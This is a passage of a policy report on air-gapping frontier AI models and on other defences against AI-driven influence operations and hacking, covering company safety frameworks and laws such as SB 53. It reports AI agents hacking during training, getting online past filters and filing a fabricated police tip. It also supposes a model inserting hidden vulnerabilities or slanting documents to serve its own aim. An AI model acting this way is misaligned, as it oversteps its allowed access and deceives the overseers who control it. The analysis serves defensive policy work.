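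The new limits also apply mainly to models in training and testing. OpenAI distinguishes these research settings from customers' use of its released models. Many customers want an agent because it can search the web, fill in forms and send messages. They run it with safeguards that the testers had switched off, but also with a live internet connection, which the companies have now taken away from many of their own researchers.

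## Which harms disconnection would prevent

AI companies have disconnected their models mainly during training and testing. But nearly all known influence operations that used AI relied on models that were already on sale or that the operators ran on their own computers. Isolating models in the laboratory would not have stopped those operations. It would do much more to stop an AI system from breaking into computers or starting a campaign of its own.

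The table assumes a strict air gap around the model and its sandbox. "Company use" means use by the developer's own staff.

| Would an air gap stop it? | Training | Evaluation | Company use | Public release | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence operation run by people | Little to stop, since outsiders have no access | Little to stop, since few outsiders have access | No, staff can carry text out | No, users can post the text themselves | No, operators control their own copies |
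| Influence operation begun by the AI | Yes, unless staff publish its output | Yes, unless staff publish its output | Mostly, but staff may publish its text | Only by ending the online service | Only if the owner isolates the copy |
| Hacking by the AI | Yes, unless staff carry out harmful files | Yes, unless staff carry out harmful files | Mostly, but staff may install its code elsewhere | Only by ending the online service | Only if the owner isolates the copy |
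| Persuasion of the AI's users or staff | No, but few people read the output | No, but testers can limit what they read | No | No | No |

### Hacking and campaigns begun by an AI

A working air gap would have prevented the 2026 break-ins that began in training or testing. Its main weakness against hacking is that staff can carry code written by the model across the gap. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets new AI laws, lists the ability to insert "hidden vulnerabilities that survive expert review" as an example of a serious loss-of-control risk. An engineer who installed such code on a connected machine could unknowingly let an attacker in. This is most likely when the company uses the model internally, because employees want the code for real products.

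An air gap would also block a campaign that the AI started itself. No AI system is known to have done this, so in this case the air gap would be a precaution against something that may never happen.

An ordinary public release ends both benefits. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards for release and later took its frontier models offline during training, as Campbell reported. Once customers are using a model online, those safeguards have to provide the protection that isolation did before.

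### Influence operations run by people

The Russian campaign for the fake Burke Institute shows why an air gap does little to prevent misuse. The operators typed requests in Russian, and ChatGPT wrote comments, mostly in English, which accounts posted on Substack, Telegram, X, Facebook and LinkedIn. ChatGPT did not need to browse the web or log in to anything. OpenAI doesn't allow people in Russia to use its models, but the operators hid their location with VPNs, which route traffic through another country.

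To stop this with an air gap, OpenAI would have had to disconnect ChatGPT from its customers. A company can sell a model that runs inside a closed network, as Microsoft did for American intelligence agencies. But most customers want to use a model from their own phone or computer, often to book a flight or check the news, so isolating it after release would remove most of its usefulness.

A developer could also keep a model permanently isolated and never release it. That would prevent outsiders from misusing it, but it would reduce the total amount of propaganda only if operators had no other model nearly as good. They usually have one, since even GPT-3, which dates from 2020, wrote propaganda articles almost as persuasive as the human originals.

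Isolation is even less useful once a developer publishes a model's weights. An operator could run the model on an air-gapped computer, copy its posts to a phone and publish them from there.

### Persuasion of users and staff

An air gap does not stop a model from persuading the people who read its output, which is Chalmers's dilemma in practice. The risk is low in training, where software scores most of the output without anyone reading it, but staff who use the model for its answers can't avoid that risk.

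Companies can limit what one persuaded employee could do. According to its governance framework, OpenAI screens its staff, watches for unusual behaviour and requires several people to approve some kinds of access to unreleased weights. These rules make it harder to steal a model, but they would not prevent an employee from publishing an essay the model wrote, since employees publish things all the time.

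### An offline model whose text people publish

Suppose a company keeps its newest model behind a strict air gap and lets 40 people in its policy and publicity departments use it. Each person takes out two documents a day that the model has written, such as a press release or a briefing for a legislator. If each document is 500 words long, the company publishes 80 documents, or 40,000 words, a day under its own name.

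The air gap still prevents many harms. The model can't open fake accounts, send a private message to a general or post anything at a time it chooses. It can't run a swarm, because each persona would have to wait for someone to carry questions in and answers out. It also can't try a thousand versions of a message to see which works best. If it wrote a fake missile warning, an employee would have to decide to release it.

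But 40,000 words a day get out, along with any slant they contain. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that English carries about one bit of information per letter, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. By that estimate, the documents would carry about 200,000 bits a day, whereas a sheet of 100 pass or fail marks carries at most 100. The words would also seem more credible than posts from a fake account, because they would come from a well-known company whose staff had apparently checked them.

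Suppose that one document in ten leans slightly towards weaker regulation of AI, either because of a flaw in training or because the model has some aim of its own. If an editor has a 5% chance of noticing the slant in each of these eight documents, the chance that somebody notices at least one is about 34% in a day (1 − 0.95⁸) and 87% in a five-day week. However, an editor who notices an odd paragraph will probably just rewrite it. To discover that the model is doing this regularly, somebody would have to compare documents from several departments.

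The company is at least well placed to do that, because everything that left the isolated network passed through a point where staff could keep a copy. An online agent that posts through many services may not leave a complete record.

A slant like this might sway a few legislators on a technical question, particularly if they had no firm view, but it is hard to see how it could start a massacre. The bigger danger in this example is probably that the 40 employees, who read the model's arguments all day, come to think the air gap is unnecessary.

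### Limits on what agents can do online

A developer can still restrict how a model uses its internet connection after releasing it for sale. It can filter access, require the user to approve each post, cap the number of messages an agent sends in a day, or stop the agent from opening accounts. A rule against submitting forms would have stopped Claude from sending an invented murder tip through the Philadelphia police website.

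These limits work better against unauthorised action than against misuse. If a person must approve each post, a propagandist will approve them all. A cap on posting hinders the propagandist more, but they can still have the model write the messages and send them with ordinary software. Filters can also miss some routes to the internet, as OpenAI learned when its agents got online through a software server.

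Making accounts more expensive can affect every operator, whatever model they use. Jon Roozenbeek, Sander van der Linden and their colleagues at Cambridge reported in *Science* in 2025 that verifying a fake account by text message cost an average of about 26 cents in the United States and $4.93 in Japan. At those prices, 5,000 accounts would cost $1,300 with American numbers and nearly $25,000 with Japanese ones. The higher price might deter a small fraudster, but a government could easily pay it.

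### Detecting misuse

The developer of an online model can look for and ban customers who are running influence operations. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI now monitors most uses of its models, inside and outside the company.

There is good evidence that this uncovers operations. In the Burke Institute case, OpenAI traced some AI-written posts to the institute's website and a dozen Telegram channels, whose logos one operator had made with ChatGPT. Most of the operation did not depend on ChatGPT, but using it exposed the operators.

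Whether detection prevents harm is less clear. The campaign's audience was small before OpenAI banned the accounts, and the bans did not remove the website or the channels' followers. Banned operators can also switch to an open-weight model, which no company monitors. Switching takes some effort and may lower the quality of their output, but no published study seems to have measured how many operators give up instead.

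### Marking AI-made content

Developers can mark what their models produce so that people can recognise it later. One method is to give a picture or video a signed record of how it was made. OpenAI helps run C2PA, the industry group behind the main standard for such records. The method's weakness is that a screenshot does not include the record.

A watermark is harder to remove because it is part of the content. In text, a secret key divides the possible next words into favoured and unfavoured ones, and the model picks favoured words slightly more often than it otherwise would. Someone with the key can count the favoured words. If ordinary writing contains 50% favoured words and watermarked writing 65%, a 200-word article from the model will have about 130. A human writer would use at least that many by chance less than once in 50,000 articles. But a 20-word comment from the model will have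 about 13, and a human would use at least that many about one time in eight. A text watermark is therefore of little use for spotting the short posts that most fake accounts write, and rewording a longer text can erase the watermark.

Image watermarks have already helped journalists identify a fake photograph of Nicolás Maduro in custody on the day of his capture. But telling readers that AI made something does not necessarily make it less persuasive. In a 2025 experiment by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues at Stanford, about 1,600 Americans read messages about public policy, and labeling the messages as AI-written made no clear difference to how much they changed people's opinions. Labels may matter more for a supposed photograph of an explosion, where the question is whether the event happened.

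Operators of an open-weight model can turn the marking off. If people have learned to expect a mark on every fake, they may then trust an unmarked picture more than they should.

### Proof that an account belongs to a person

Proof of personhood would let people show a website that they are human without revealing who they are. In a 2024 proposal by Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues, a government or other trusted body would check each person once and issue a single digital credential. Each website would receive a different code derived from that credential. A site could therefore limit each person to one account and stop banned users from returning under a new one. Two sites could not track the same user by comparing codes.

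Requiring credentials would make a swarm harder to run because 5,000 personas would need 5,000 people's credentials. The operator could still rent them, which would cost $100,000 at $20 each. The risk of losing their own access to the site should discourage some people from lending theirs. The requirement would not stop a real person from posting AI-written text from one account, and it could silence people who can't get a credential or don't trust the government that issues it.

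No country has used personhood credentials on a large scale for long enough to show whether they reduce influence operations. The closest precedent is probably South Korea, which from 2007 required users of large websites to verify their real identities before posting. The Constitutional Court struck down the rule in 2012, finding no good evidence that it had reduced illegal posts and noting that users had moved to foreign sites. The rule is weak evidence about personhood credentials because it was much more intrusive than Adler and Hitzig's proposal and targeted abusive comments rather than fake accounts. But users could just as easily leave a site that required credentials.

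### Action by platforms

Social media companies can remove fake accounts, slow down the forwarding of messages and stop recommending posts that seem coordinated. They don't need to know which model wrote a post, or even whether AI did, so these measures still apply when the operator uses an open-weight model.

The evidence for these measures is better than for most of the others. After the storming of the US Capitol in January 2021, Twitter removed about 70,000 accounts. Stefan McCabe, Diogo Ferrari and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that links to unreliable sources then spread less, including among people who had followed the removed accounts and stayed on Twitter. They could not fully separate the effect of the removals from the effects of other events that month. The finding that Germany's law on illegal hate speech reduced attacks on refugees is more relevant to mass violence,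 because it concerns what people did offline.

A platform has to be willing to act, though, and to have staff who understand the language. Both were lacking in Myanmar in 2017. Platforms also can't do much about a private message to one official.

### Company thresholds for manipulation

The big AI companies publish frameworks listing the abilities that would make a model too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. In these frameworks, the companies have treated persuasion very differently from hacking.

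OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, included persuasion. Its highest threshold, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was the ability to persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests. None of the persuasion experiments has tested a standard this strict.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) dropped persuasion from the categories it tracks and kept biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. To be tracked, a risk must now be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and new means that nobody could have done the same thing with the tools of 2021. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit these criteria and that many of the problems needed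 solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It continued to ban political campaigning and lobbying with its products, and to investigate influence operations.

By this definition, a campaign that caused a massacre of 800 people would not be severe enough. Many campaigns would also fail the novelty condition, because human propagandists could have run them in 2021. A forged warning that caused a nuclear war would easily meet the severity and immediacy conditions, but it would be hard to measure a model's ability to cause one.

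Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that experts disagreed about the change. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that detects political deepfakes, called it a mistake "given the increasing persuasive power of LLMs". An anonymous AI safety researcher thought it was reasonable to deal with disinformation through the terms of service, partly because persuasion is hard to test before release and its harms are vaguer than those of a biological attack. Mowshowitz accepted that society has to deal with much of the problem but didn't think this excused OpenAI from tracking it.

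OpenAI returned to the subject in May 2026, when it published its governance framework to meet legal requirements in California and Europe. The document lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four kinds of risk and explicitly includes influence operations and election interference. It sets out three levels of danger for each of hacking, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". OpenAI says that monitoring after release may be a better way to deal with these risks than testing beforehand.

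That argument is reasonable for ChatGPT, because the danger of an influence operation depends largely on the operator's accounts and audience, which no laboratory test can reproduce. It doesn't work for open-weight models, such as the two OpenAI released in August 2025. OpenAI can't monitor what people do with their own copies, so testing before release is its only chance to learn how manipulative such a model could be.

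OpenAI was changing its main framework again by August 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that it did so because Astra was close to the critical threshold for hacking, so concern about persuasion did not prompt the change.

Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, to the point where severe harm becomes more likely. The company calls this threshold exploratory.

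Google DeepMind (2026) describes how it tests whether models manipulate people. Researchers record participants' opinions and randomly assign each participant to one of three groups. One group gets information without AI, another talks to a model explicitly told to steer them, and the third talks to a model not explicitly told to do so. Researchers then measure opinions again and give participants a chance to act on them. This shows how often a model tries to manipulate people and how effective those attempts are. Developers can therefore measure manipulation to some extent before release, although results from paid volunteers are a poor guide to how a frightened president would respond.

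A model that reached the threshold would not have to go offline. Google DeepMind recommends protecting the model's weights against theft, but only at the lowest security level in its framework. It argues that manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and that society can defend itself. That argument applies less to a forged missile warning. The framework also lets the company publish a model's weights if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. Frontier Risk writes in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that such decisions still rest on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

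### What the law requires

The European Union has the most explicit rules on manipulation. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI includes a safety chapter for the most advanced models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies following it must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. If they find a risk unacceptable, they must reduce it and assess it again. Members of the European Parliament complained in 2025 that a draft made testing for disinformation voluntary. The final version is stricter on this point. The code's definition covers attempts to manipulate "high-stakes decision-makers" as well as large populations, which would include a forgery aimed at a president and a few advisers.

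The chairs who drafted the safety chapter describe the code as a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, whose requirements are compulsory. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* reports that the code had 29 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, before enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. Meta, which publishes the Llama models, had not signed.

European regulators also seem interested in what happens after release. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* describes a July 2026 meeting about supplementing pre-release tests with information on how people use models.

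California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, largely leaves influence operations out. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident in which the model does one of three things: gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or escapes the control of its developer or user.

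If a militia leader used a chatbot to write rumours that led to 500 deaths, the case would meet the law's test of scale but probably none of the other three. The chatbot would not have helped with such a weapon, a person would have directed it throughout, and it would not have escaped anybody's control. The law could treat the same massacre as a catastrophe if an AI system had escaped and incited it, but it probably doesn't cover the human-run campaigns that already exist.

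SB 53 makes large developers publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. That partly addresses a concern that *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) raises about risky uses of advanced models out of public view. But the only incidents companies must report are "critical safety incidents", most of which involve death, injury or an actual catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face hurt nobody, so it would probably count only if the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and had made a catastrophe materially more likely.

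Neither SB 53 nor the European code requires a company to keep a model off the internet at any stage, and no other AI law is known to do so. OpenAI and Anthropic disconnected their models by choice and could reconnect them without asking a regulator. After the 2026 break-ins, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, called for mandatory incident reporting because voluntary reports from the companies had "proven insufficient". Such a rule would help outsiders learn when isolation had failed, but it would not require anyone to isolate a model.
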